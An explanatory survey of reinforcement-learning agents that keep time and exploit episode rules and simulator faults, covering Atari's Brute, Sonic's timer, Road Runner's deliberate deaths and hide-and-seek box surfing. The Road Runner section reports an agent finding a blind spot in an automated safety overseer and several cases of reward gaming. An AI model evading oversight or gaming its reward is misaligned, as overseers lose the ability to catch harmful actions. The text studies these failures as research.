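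A fading trace is the simplest example of such activity. A unit that jumps to 1 at a cue and then keeps 99 percent of its value at each step is at 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.05 after 300. The trace changes by 0.01 per step early on but by only 0.0005 at step 300, so a single trace is poor at telling late moments apart. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, gave agents a bank of such traces with different rates of decay. A second layer combines them into units that peak one after another, at times spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. If every duration in a task doubles, the same pattern of activity moves along the row of units. These agents learned reliably over a wide range of time scales, unlike agents with an LSTM.

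### A cycle in step with the target

An agent can also keep time with a memory state that moves in a cycle. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent performing an interval timing task*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent agent to mark every fourth frame of a video, which it saw one frame per step. It earned 1 point for each correct mark and lost 1 point for each wrong or missed one. Episodes lasted 20 frames, so the maximum score was 5. The agent's choices did not affect which frame came next, so it could not use its own movements to keep track of time.

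Most of the 256 memory units came to oscillate with one peak every four frames. The units that most influenced the decision to mark a frame had the largest swings and peaked at the frames where a mark earned reward. Agents trained on intervals of two, three and five frames developed cycles of those lengths. In a variant where a red frame signaled the start of the task at a random moment, the large oscillations at the target's rhythm appeared only after that frame.

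This differs from the counter that Deverett and colleagues found, probably because the tasks differ. An agent that must reproduce an interval of unknown length needs a running count, while an agent that repeats the same short interval needs only to know where it is in the cycle. A cycle of four frames cannot distinguish frame 8 from frame 20, the last of the episode. A hopper that kept time only by cycles would need either one at least as long as the episode or several that rarely line up. For example, cycles of 16 and 19 steps return to their starting combination only after 304 steps.

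Pednekar and colleagues then tested the trained agent on other videos. It scored 5.00 on a blank video and 4.35 on a jumble of random frames, so its clock did not depend on anything in the picture. But new agents trained on a blank video, a single repeated frame or random frames all failed to learn the task. They conclude that the agent uses a coherent scene to learn the timing and later does without it. That is possible, but they trained only one agent on each of these videos, with settings chosen for the original video, and a recurrent network can in principle learn to count to four with only a blank screen as input.

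### Waiting for the soup

In the video task and the gaze task, the reward depended directly on timing. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, removes that dependence in a benchmark based on a cooking game. The agent moves around a small grid, puts an onion in an oven, and waits for soup to cook for a fixed time of 4 to 24 steps. The oven gives no sign of when the soup is ready. Once it is ready, the agent can take it at any time and earns 1 point for delivering it. Trying to take the soup too early has no effect and no penalty, so an agent that keeps trying loses nothing by having no sense of time. The discount factor is the only incentive to be fast.

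Pednekar and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the task: a feedforward network, an LSTM, and a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), which is modelled more closely on biological neurons. The recurrent networks had 8, 125 or 256 memory units. For each agent, the researchers recorded when it began the unbroken series of tries that ended with the soup, and counted how many different action sequences it used while waiting, across its various starting positions. If it always went through the same few movements, they took this as a sign that it kept time by moving, which they call embodied timing. Many different sequences suggested an internal clock, or implicit timing.

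The feedforward agents began trying the oven almost at once and used few sequences. The recurrent agents with 125 or 256 units mostly waited before trying it, started later when the soup took longer to cook, and used many different sequences. The LSTM agents came closer to the true cooking time than the CTRNN agents, but neither matched it consistently.

By both measures, an agent with no sense of time can look as if it has an internal clock. If an agent stood at the oven and tossed a coin at each step to decide whether to try it, its last unbroken series of tries would begin, on average, about half a step after the soup was ready, whether the soup took 12 steps or 24, and its action sequences would nearly always differ. Coin-tossing cannot fully explain the results, because the spread of the agent's starting times would be the same for every cooking time, and in three of the four larger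 recurrent networks the spread grew with the average starting time. Still, it would be better to test whether the agent avoids the oven throughout the early part of the wait.

Other tasks in the benchmark give clearer evidence about timekeeping. In one, the agent can take the soup at any time but earns the full point only at the right moment, and a signal on the oven indicates which of several durations applies. When the agent had to act on the exact step, LSTM agents of every size mastered at least one duration, while the CTRNN agents mastered none. With a wider time window, 83 percent of CTRNN runs mastered five durations within the training budget, compared with 42 percent of LSTM runs.

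In another task, the oven shows when the soup is ready, and the agent must deliver it to one counter after a short cooking time and to another after a long one. LSTM agents with 125 units sorted the durations correctly in every run. Feedforward agents always delivered the soup but sorted it correctly in only 8.3 percent of runs. Pednekar and colleagues contrast this with the feedforward agent's success in the gaze task and conclude that the learning algorithm alone cannot make up for the missing memory here. The size of the kitchen probably matters too. A deterministic policy without memory can keep time only for as long as it keeps reaching new situations, and a grid of at most 15 cells offers far fewer of these than a gaze moving across a screen.

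### Stopping one clock and not the other

Recordings of gaze and memory suggest where an agent keeps its clock, but a fixed routine could be a way of passing the time while some other process counts. Interfering with one possible clock and leaving the other alone gives a more direct answer. In the case of the gaze task, the expected results would be:

| Intervention | Clock in memory | Clock made of movement |
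|---|---|---|
| Hold the gaze still for 20 frames | Looks at the target about on time | Looks at it about 20 frames late |
| Freeze the picture, apart from the cues | Keeps counting | Stops counting |
| Clear the memory partway through | Loses the count | No change |
| Present a longer interval | Follows it while the count can grow | Follows it until the path runs out |

Deverett and colleagues ran only the last of these tests. It is a good test of whether an agent has learned a rule or a list of durations, but a poor test of where the clock is, since both kinds of clock can extend to new durations. The recurrent agent handled new durations better. In the soup-sorting task, agents that had learned a short and a long duration also generally sorted the durations in between sensibly, although they had never trained on them.

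The blank video is the clearest example of a frozen scene. Every blank frame looks the same to a feedforward policy, so such a policy could not have marked exactly every fourth one. The agent's perfect score therefore shows that it kept time using its memory. In a task with cues, the experimenter has to let the agent observe the cues, or even an agent with a good internal clock will not know when to start timing.

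The best evidence on what happens when movement is blocked comes from animals. Rats on a motorized treadmill could get a reward by approaching it after a fixed wait, and they mostly learned to let the belt carry them to the back and then run forward. Their timing got worse when they departed from this routine, and rats trained in conditions designed to prevent it never became as accurate. *A behavioral integration mechanism underlies action timing* reports a more direct test, in which experimenters used light to stimulate groups of brain cells in mice and so changed how active the mice were while they waited. Both increases and decreases in activity shifted the moment of the decision. Stimulating the brain might also disturb an internal clock directly, but the shifts were consistent across several groups of cells, which makes that explanation less likely.

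Clearing the memory matters most in agents that could keep time either in memory or through a routine of actions, because an agent with a memory may not use it to keep time. In the exact version of the cooking task, two runs of the smallest LSTM, with 8 units, got further than any of the larger LSTMs, and this network used fewer different action sequences. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that a fixed routine may suit exact timing better than an internal count, though they rightly treat the result from two runs as preliminary. If the 8-unit agent does keep time by its routine, clearing its memory in the middle of a wait should hardly affect it, but pushing it one cell off course should disrupt its timing.

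### From an interval to a time limit

The agents in the gaze and video tasks had to keep time to earn their reward. Agents in the basic cooking task did not, but the larger recurrent ones seem to have timed their wait anyway, which suggests that a sense of time can develop without being directly rewarded. The wait was still part of the task, though, and the agent found out in each episode whether the soup was ready. A time limit gives no such feedback within the episode, because the episode ends when the limit is reached.

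All of these agents also trained under time limits. The gaze task stopped after 300 seconds or 50 trials, the video after 20 frames, and the cooking game after 200 steps. None of the experiments tested whether the agents kept track of these limits, and the agents had little reason to. A successful agent in the cooking game finishes long before step 200, and the gaze agent earns its reward trial by trial and needs the same behaviour in late trials as in early ones.

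A hopper whose training treats the time limit as a real ending has a reason to time its dive, but it needs an accurate clock. With the invented numbers from the previous section, the best dive gains only 30 points over hopping to the end. The hopper loses 3 of those points for each step it dives too early and 1 for each step it dives too late, so a hopper with an imprecise clock should aim late. With a 300-step limit, it has to start its dive between step 260 and the end to gain anything. The gaze agents timed intervals of at most about 100 frames, and the cooking agents timed intervals of a few dozen steps.

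Even with a perfect count of the steps since the reset, the hopper's policy would have very little information about its situation. Its weights would encode that a lunge at around step 270 earns reward. But neither the count nor the weights would represent that a wrapper around the simulator stops the run, that the robot will start again from standing, or that an algorithm will use the rewards to adjust the policy. The policy can use the count without representing why the episode ends.

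No published experiment seems to have looked for an internal clock in an agent trained only under a time limit, though one would not be hard to run. Two groups of recurrent hoppers would train without a clock in their observations, with the time limit treated as an ending. The limit would be exactly 300 steps for the first group and would vary at random between 200 and 400 for the second, so that counting steps would predict the end much less well. If only the first group learned to dive near step 270, those hoppers would very likely be keeping time somehow. Reading the number of steps from their memory would not show that they keep time there, because the random network in the gaze task suggests that elapsed time can be read from almost any recurrent network. Copying the memory from a late step into a hopper at an early one, the test suggested in the first section, would settle whether they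 do.

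## Atari agents that exploit resets and deaths

A policy that acts on a step count alone can do well only if the same step always brings the same situation. The Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for testing agents on dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console, used to guarantee this. The console had no source of randomness, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the platform's code also started each game from one fixed state. In almost every game, the same joystick moves therefore produced exactly the same frames.

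An agent can score well under these conditions by finding one good sequence of moves and repeating it regardless of what is on the screen, which engineers call open-loop control. A closed-loop agent chooses its moves in response to what it observes.

### The Brute

The Brute is an algorithm designed to exploit this determinism. It stores every game it has played as a path through a tree, in which each node represents everything that has happened since the start of the game. Because the game is deterministic, the moves alone identify each node, and the images stored with them add no information.

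After each game, the Brute works backwards along the path it has just played and gives each move a value, which is the reward it brought plus the highest value found so far at the next point. The Brute can always collect at least that much by repeating the same moves. Moves it has never tried count as minus infinity. In the next game it follows the best path it knows and occasionally makes a random move, less often at points it has visited many times. A random move usually leads to a point it has never visited, where all moves are equally unknown, so the Brute plays at random until the game ends. It adopts the new path only if that path scored more.

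Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning agents on five games. One was DQN (deep Q-network), a neural network that estimates the value of each move from the last four frames. The other used the Sarsa(λ) learning rule with a simpler, linear estimate based on the relative positions of coloured shapes on the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and the researchers averaged its scores over the last 100 games. They then repeated the experiment with "sticky actions", which make the platform ignore the agent's choice and repeat the previous move with probability 0.25 at every frame. The table gives the average score with and without sticky actions.

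| Game | The Brute | Linear agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat both learning agents on Asterix and Space Invaders, by about two to one on Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison from 2015, which used a different way of scoring, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. It did badly on Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a busy road, probably because random moves rarely get it all the way across.

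Sticky actions reduced the Brute's scores by 60 to 100 percent, though they delay a change of move by only a third of a frame on average, or about six thousandths of a second. Each change has a 0.75 chance of taking effect on time, so if the agent changes its move 20 times in a game, the chance that none is delayed is only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. After the first delay that alters the picture, the Brute is usually at a point it has never visited, so it plays at random. DQN chooses its moves from the current picture, so it can carry on after a delay, and its scores hardly changed.

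The Brute trained afresh with sticky actions, so the comparison shows that its way of learning fails in a game with some randomness. A sequence it had already learned would also fail, because a fixed list of moves cannot respond to anything. Such a sequence is the clearest case of a fixed habit in the Atari games, since each move depends only on how many moves came before it. The Brute's designers knew that the games were deterministic and built the algorithm around this, so the Brute did not discover it.

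Researchers had earlier tried gentler remedies, such as beginning each test with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, or starting from positions taken from a human player's game. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still perform well under both, since the game remains deterministic after the start and the agent can learn a separate sequence of actions for each starting position. These starts also allow exploits that need perfect timing, including one that uses a bug in Q*bert. A learned network can be just as brittle as the Brute. In a 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, networks evolved in the deterministic games did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but lost less when conditions changed.

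### A timer in the corner of the screen

An agent that does look at the screen can still use it to track its progress. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 levels they had not seen. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, picked out the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and other background objects. All of these change as the character advances, with the timer running on and the background moving backwards.

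They then trained an agent on the scoreboard alone, with the rest of the picture hidden. It still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. The scoreboard shows no gaps or enemies, so the agent cannot react to them. It can only learn which moves tend to earn reward at each scoreboard reading, much as the Brute does with its count of moves.

Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, in which an agent learns to use features of its observations that correlate with reward in training but have nothing to do with how the game works. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on the new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The spread between training runs was about 40, so the gain is probably real, but it is only about 10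 percent. The test rewards are not directly comparable with the training reward of 5,000 because testing began at various points in the levels. Still, the agents' poor performance on new levels seems to have had mostly other causes.

A small example shows why training alone does not remove such a cue. Suppose the right action is always −x, where x is a robot's distance from a mark. The agent receives x and a decorative number, which always equals 2x on the training level. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = −1 give the right action on this level. If training starts from zero and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, it ends with the smallest weights that work, w₁ = −0.2 and w₂ = −0.4. The decorative number then contributes 80% of the action. On a new level where that number equals −2x, the agent's action is −0.2x +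 0.8x = 0.6x, which drives the robot away from the mark. Training on both levels at once leaves only one solution, w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 0.

Song and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a one-step control problem. In their simulations, adding more irrelevant numbers to the observation likewise widened the gap between training and test performance. Larger networks often did better on new levels. When networks saw only the irrelevant part of the observation, the smallest of three could memorize 30 levels but not 50, while the largest could not memorize even two. An agent's reliance on a misleading cue therefore depends on its network as well as its training levels.

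Of the four readings of an exploit, the one that fits the Sonic agents is following a cue. Their timer works like the time-aware hopper's extra input, except that nobody meant to provide it. Agents learn somewhat better when the scoreboard is blacked out during training. A more direct test would be to set the timer ten seconds ahead for a trained agent. If the agent uses the timer to decide when to jump, it should jump in the wrong places.

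### Dying to stay on level 1

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects birdseed while a coyote chases it, and loses a life when the coyote catches it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that agents were already known to find, in which the agent lets itself be killed at a precise moment near the end of level 1 and the game sends it back to repeat part of the level. The agent earns more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

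Saunders and colleagues do not give the points involved, but an example with invented numbers can show when dying raises the score. Suppose the game gives three lives, the last stretch of level 1 is worth 2,000 points each time the agent runs it, and an agent with little practice on level 2 collects 500 points there with each life. An agent that reaches the end of level 1 with all three lives can go on and earn 3 × 500 = 1,500 more points. Or it can die twice just before the end, run the stretch two more times, and enter level 2 with its last life, which earns it 2 × 2,000 + 500 = 4,500 more points.

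With each deliberate death, the agent gains the points from a replay but loses the points that life would have earned on level 2. In this example, dying deliberately raises the score as long as the agent averages less than 2,000 points per life on level 2. The agent has to die near the end of the stretch to gain the full 2,000 points, because it repeats only what it has already run. If it dies halfway along, it gains only 1,000 extra points, and if it dies just after entering level 2, it gains none.

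The exploit also slows the learning that would make it no longer worthwhile. An agent that dies twice on purpose plays level 2 with one life in each game instead of three, so it gets a third of the practice. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, and say a human player would never be stuck in it. Discounting may add to the problem. Their agent used γ = 0.99, so a loss 300 steps ahead counts for only about 5 percent of its size, which gives the agent little incentive to save lives.

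An episode here is a whole game with several lives, so the exploit happens within one episode. It doesn't require the agent to take later episodes into account. That possibility comes up later, with the digital organisms.

### An overseer that does not recognize every death

Saunders and colleagues wanted to train agents that never cause a catastrophe, even while learning. In Road Runner, they counted any death on level 1 as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the game at reduced speed and blocked each move that was about to get the bird killed. The software replaced the blocked move with a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of the training.

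At first the agent rarely died, but after 16 million frames its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that it had found another way to die, by running along the top of the screen to the right corner and waiting there for the coyote. The agent is rarely in that position, so the Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger. An even earlier version of the Blocker had failed in other ways.

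The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. With no oversight, it was one in 200.

Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as conducting a random search for examples that fool the Blocker. Deaths that the Blocker recognized brought a penalty and no replay, but it did not block deaths in the corner, so the learning algorithm made going to the corner more likely. This search did not require the agent to represent the Blocker or its blind spot. A policy that goes to the corner when a certain part of level 1 comes into view is enough, and the screen shows everything such a policy needs. The agent's memory, an LSTM with 256 units, could in principle have carried more information, but its reported behaviour can be explained without that.

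The researchers also compared the Blocker with a penalty alone. In that version, the agent could make the fatal move but lost 15,000 points more than the best return it could otherwise earn, so dying could never increase its total return. The agent died less often, but deaths did not stop, and at random times it became stuck with a policy that died quickly. A test in Pong, where moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as the catastrophe, suggests a reason. An agent that avoids catastrophes stops collecting examples of them, and its network forgets what it had learned about them as training continues. A trained Pong agent attempted no catastrophes when the researchers switched off learning and had it always choose its most probable move. With learning on, the same kind of agent attempted one in about 8 percent of games.

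Another remedy is to treat each lost life as the end of an episode during training. The value of a death then includes only the reward at that step, not the points from the replay. DQN's developers trained it this way in 2015 so that it would learn to avoid losing lives. Machado and colleagues nevertheless recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, because counting lives uses knowledge of the particular game and earlier work had found that it can reduce an agent's performance.

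### When ending an episode pays

Road Runner is unusual because dying leads to more reward. In most tasks, the agent receives no further reward after an episode ends, so ending early benefits it only if the rewards it would otherwise have collected are negative.

Take a maze in which every step costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 10, and the goal is 20 steps away. Finishing returns −20 + 10 = −10. If the agent can end the episode at once, for example by walking into a pit next to the start, it returns −1. Ending at once is better by 9 points, although the designer meant the step cost only as a reason to hurry. With a goal reward G, a step cost c and a distance of d steps, finishing beats the pit only if

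G − c·d > −c, or G > c(d − 1).

If the goal is worth 10 points, the agent should finish when it is at most 10 steps away and jump into the pit when it is 12 or more steps away. At 11 steps, the two choices are equally good.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines a similar problem in pendulum balancing. The agent receives a penalty at every step, and the episode ends early if the pendulum leaves the permitted region. This led to a policy that drives the pendulum out of the region to stop the penalties. The paper suggests adding a penalty for ending early or a bonus for each step survived.

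Both remedies have to be the right size. In the maze, a penalty of more than 9 points for jumping into the pit makes finishing the better choice from 20 steps away, but from 50 steps away the penalty must exceed 39. A bonus of 2 points per step turns the 1-point cost of each step into a 1-point gain. The agent then has no reason to jump into the pit, but it also has no reason to reach the goal, because wandering for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points.

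Although step costs can lead an agent into a pit, designers still use them because they help it learn. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) explains that an agent rewarded only at the goal has no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance, which in the worst case takes time exponential in the number of states. With a cost on every step, moves the agent has already tried look worse than those it has not, so it tries new ones.

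### Rewards that favour survival

Sometimes designers do not choose the sign of the reward deliberately. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises as its moves look more like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual formulas for this reward favour either long or short episodes, whatever the expert does.

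One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so each further step adds to the total and the agent gains by staying alive. Kostrikov and colleagues call this an implicit survival bonus. Another, log D, is never positive, so each further step lowers the total and the agent gains by ending the episode. Both biases arise because the software gives a reward of zero after an episode ends, which is the worst possible reward under the first formula and the best under the second.

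Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first bias with a task that has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and on to the goal. The agent does the same, except that it first goes back from the middle to the start once. A fully trained discriminator comparing the two gives a reward of about 0.3 for going from the start to the middle, 0.477 for going to the goal and nothing for going back, which the expert never does. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

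- expert: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77;
- agent: 0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06.

The detour gives a higher return because the agent collects the first reward twice and reaches the goal only slightly later. The expert's route would be better only if the reward for the step to the goal were about 50 times the reward for the first step. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias and illustrates it with an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward R for every expert move and nothing for any other. In the three-state task, an agent that goes back and forth forever would earn about 50R, while the expert's route earns 1.99R.

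In tasks that reward staying upright, the same bias can look like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a hopper without expert recordings, using a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave D = 0.5 for every move, so the hopper received the same positive reward at each step. It still reached a return of about 1,000 on the environment's own reward, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than a policy trained directly to copy the expert's moves. A hopper gets about as much by standing still, so this one may have learned little more than not to fall. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. An agent with the always-positive reward completely failed to imitate the human demonstrations, even with 600 of them.

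A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards, but agents can exploit it too. Its rewards are negative early in training because the discriminator can easily tell a novice agent from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents commonly learned to finish episodes early to avoid these penalties instead of imitating the expert.

Their remedy is to treat the end of an episode as entry into a further state that the agent never leaves, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. If every step gives a reward of 0.3, the final state also gives 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.99, then ending the episode and continuing it have the same value, 0.99 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 29.7, so the agent gains nothing just by living longer. If experts normally end their episodes by reaching a goal, the discriminator learns to reward the final state, and the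 agent learns to get there. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks. The drawbacks, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), are that each environment needs extra code to add the final state, and that a task of limited length becomes an endless one.

Testing an algorithm on one task won't reveal a bias towards early endings or survival if the bias happens to suit that task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for imitation learning, therefore includes a pair of tasks in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until the time limit or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards early endings does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, and one biased towards survival does the opposite.

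### A humanoid without a height reset

The rule that ends an episode can also hide a behaviour. In the simulated humanoid, a two-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as it can, the software usually ends the episode when the torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues say this rule saves computing time and keeps learning stable. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the floor for the rest of the episode, losing reward for the energy it uses, and these penalties would count against the good steps that came before.

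Batra and colleagues removed the height rule to see what their method would find. The method, presented in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), looks for many different ways of moving and keeps the best example of each. It sorts them by the proportion of time each foot touches the ground. One humanoid in the original collection, for example, moved by jumping, with its left foot on the ground 30 percent of the time and its right foot 22 percent.

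The researchers had assumed that the robot couldn't move without either foot ever touching the ground, since it has to push off from something. Once they removed the height rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, gliding along the floor with its torso and hands in the air. Neither foot touched the ground more than a tiny fraction of the time. Dharna and colleagues compare this with a six-legged robot, trained by a related method, that flipped upside down to move without using its feet.

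The humanoid is the opposite case from the agent in the maze. Under the height rule, a robot that fell lost all the reward it might have earned afterwards, so it never had a chance to get good at moving on the floor. Removing the rule removed that penalty. The search for variety probably mattered too, because it could keep early versions that glided poorly, which an ordinary search for speed would have discarded.

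Dharna and colleagues count the humanoid among agents that exploit weaknesses in their environment. This classification is doubtful. The humanoid gained nothing from an artificial stop or restart, since the researchers had just removed the one that mattered, and it is unclear whether gliding depends on a fault in the simulated contact with the floor. Gliding also served the stated aim of finding varied gaits across the whole range of foot-contact proportions, including values that the researchers had thought out of reach.

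The gliding humanoid's policy needs to represent very little. It maps joint positions and speeds to movements, and its observations don't indicate whether a height rule applies. If the researchers restored the rule and ran the same policy, the humanoid would presumably drop to its hips as before, and the software would end the episode.

### Changing the rules for a trained agent

In most of these experiments, researchers changed the setup and then trained an agent in it. The results show how learning responds to the rules for starting and ending episodes. They are much weaker evidence of what a trained agent represents, because each agent had millions of steps to adapt to the new rules. Changing a rule for an agent whose weights stay fixed would test this more directly, but only the Pong tests switched off learning.

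| Change for a trained agent | Habit or cue-following predicts | A policy that tracks the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonic: the timer runs ten seconds ahead | Jumps in the wrong places | Ignores the timer when it conflicts with the scenery |
| Road Runner: a death no longer sends the bird back to level 1 | Keeps dying at the same place in every game | Stops after the first death that brings no replay |
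| Road Runner: the Blocker is removed | Still goes to the corner to die | May die somewhere more convenient, once it has evidence that it can |
| Humanoid: the height rule returns | Drops to its hips and the episode ends | Stays upright after an episode has ended early, if memory lasts between episodes |

The second test is the most useful because Road Runner gives the player several lives in one game. After its first deliberate death, an agent with a memory can observe that the next life begins on level 2. The researchers can then put it back near the end of level 1 and see whether it lets the coyote catch it again. For a fair test, they would first have to train the agent with a rule that varied from game to game. Otherwise, another death in the same place would show only that the agent had no chance to learn that the rule can change.

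## Agents that exploit errors in a simulator

The Road Runner agent exploited a rule that the game's programmers had written on purpose, but other agents exploit mistakes. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of designs by random variation and selection. They use the term "unintended debugging" for cases where such an algorithm reveals and exploits a previously unknown software or hardware bug.

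Game companies can use this tendency to test their games. For *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues built a small game level in which one wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops a character from passing through an object. A scripted character followed its map of the walkable ground and never went through that wall. The learning agents received a small reward each time they moved towards their goal and an equal penalty each time they moved away. Early in training they spread evenly over the level, and by the end they walked straight through the faulty wall.

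The agent could pass through the wall without regarding it as faulty. It received its position relative to the goal, some facts about its own motion, and the readings of 12 rays cast in various directions. Game engines commonly test such rays against collision meshes. If this one did, the rays also passed through the wall, and the agent had no sign that a wall was there. Bergdahl and colleagues consider it an advantage for finding exploits that their agents, unlike human testers, have no prior understanding of how a game is meant to be played.

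### Hide-and-seek in an arena without edges

The best-known exploits of this kind come from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena simulated with MuJoCo, the engine also used for the hopper. The arena contained three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it. For the first 96 of an episode's 240 steps, the seekers could not move and neither team earned rewards. After that, the hiders earned 1 point for each step in which no seeker could see any of them, and lost 1 point for each step otherwise. The seekers' rewards were the reverse.

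The first versions of the arena had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, always keeping it between themselves and the seekers. A seeker that moves no faster than a hider can never make up a 96-step head start on endless ground. The policy needs very little information, since it only has to hold on to the wall and keep backing away.

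Accounts differ on how common the trick was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders ran off with a box "in rare cases" when no penalty discouraged it. The site was passing on a list of surprising behaviours from OpenAI, where the team worked.

The researchers added walls to limit the playing area and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A hider gains 2 points a step by being hidden instead of seen, so a 10-point penalty at each step outside outweighs the gain from running away. Baker and colleagues later removed the walls in an experiment with one hider and one seeker, and something like the old strategy came back. The hiders ran away, using boxes as movable shields, and never progressed to building shelters that the seekers had to break into.

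### Surfing on boxes

In the full arena with walls, the two teams went through six stages, and in each, one team had something new to overcome. Baker and colleagues saw the same progression in three training runs.

| Strategy | Team | Appears after about |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | The start of training |
| Building shelters from locked boxes | Hiders | 25 million episodes |
| Climbing in with a ramp | Seekers | 100 million |
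| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 million |
| Surfing on a box | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also puts the start of surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The other figures are rough too. Elsewhere in their paper, Baker and colleagues report that their standard setup reached the fourth stage at 132 million episodes.

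The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, because a locked ramp at the edge of the arena seemed useless. But the seekers learned to drag a box to the locked ramp, climb the ramp, and step onto the box. They then grabbed the box beneath them and rode it to the hiders' shelter.

Agents in the hide-and-seek arena can ride a box because the "move" action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Grabbing an object ties it to the agent, so the force moves both of them. A real person walks by pushing backwards against the ground. If they stood on a box and held on to it, a steady push would not move them, because the forces between them and the box would cancel out.

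Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent weighs 40 kilograms, the box weighs 60, friction with the floor is 200 newtons, and the move action applies 300 newtons. The agent and box then accelerate together at (300 − 200) / 100 = 1 metre per second per second, as if someone were towing the box with a rope.

The mistake behind surfing is more accurately placed in the code around the physics simulator than in the simulator itself. MuJoCo correctly computed the result of the forces it received, but the designers had defined an action that applies a force with no physical source. Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as a bug in the simulator, while Baker and colleagues refer to small inaccuracies in the design of the environment.

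Another of the hiders' tricks does depend on the contact physics. They pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at a certain angle, and it went through the wall and out of play. Physics engines compute contacts in small time steps and usually tolerate a slight overlap between objects, which is probably how enough force in a corner could squeeze a ramp through. This trick is not one of the six stages, but it is a better defence than locking the ramps, because a seeker can still use a locked ramp to get onto a box. The seekers also found that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle.

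### What the surfers have to know

A seeker observes the position, speed and size of the objects in its view, along with readings from 30 range sensors, and it has a memory. This is enough to find a box and a ramp and bring them together. The rooms, boxes and agents start in different places in every episode, so a seeker has to adapt its surfing to the layout it finds and cannot rely on a memorized sequence of movements.

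Later tests by Baker and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against reading much more into this behaviour. They took policies from each of the six stages, reset the last layer of the network, and trained them further on new tasks with the same objects. In one task the agent had to put boxes on marked spots, and in another it had to build a shelter around a cylinder. On both, policies from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as the others. On memory and navigation tasks, later policies did better. OpenAI concluded that the agents had the skill to move objects precisely but could not use it in other contexts after only a little further training.

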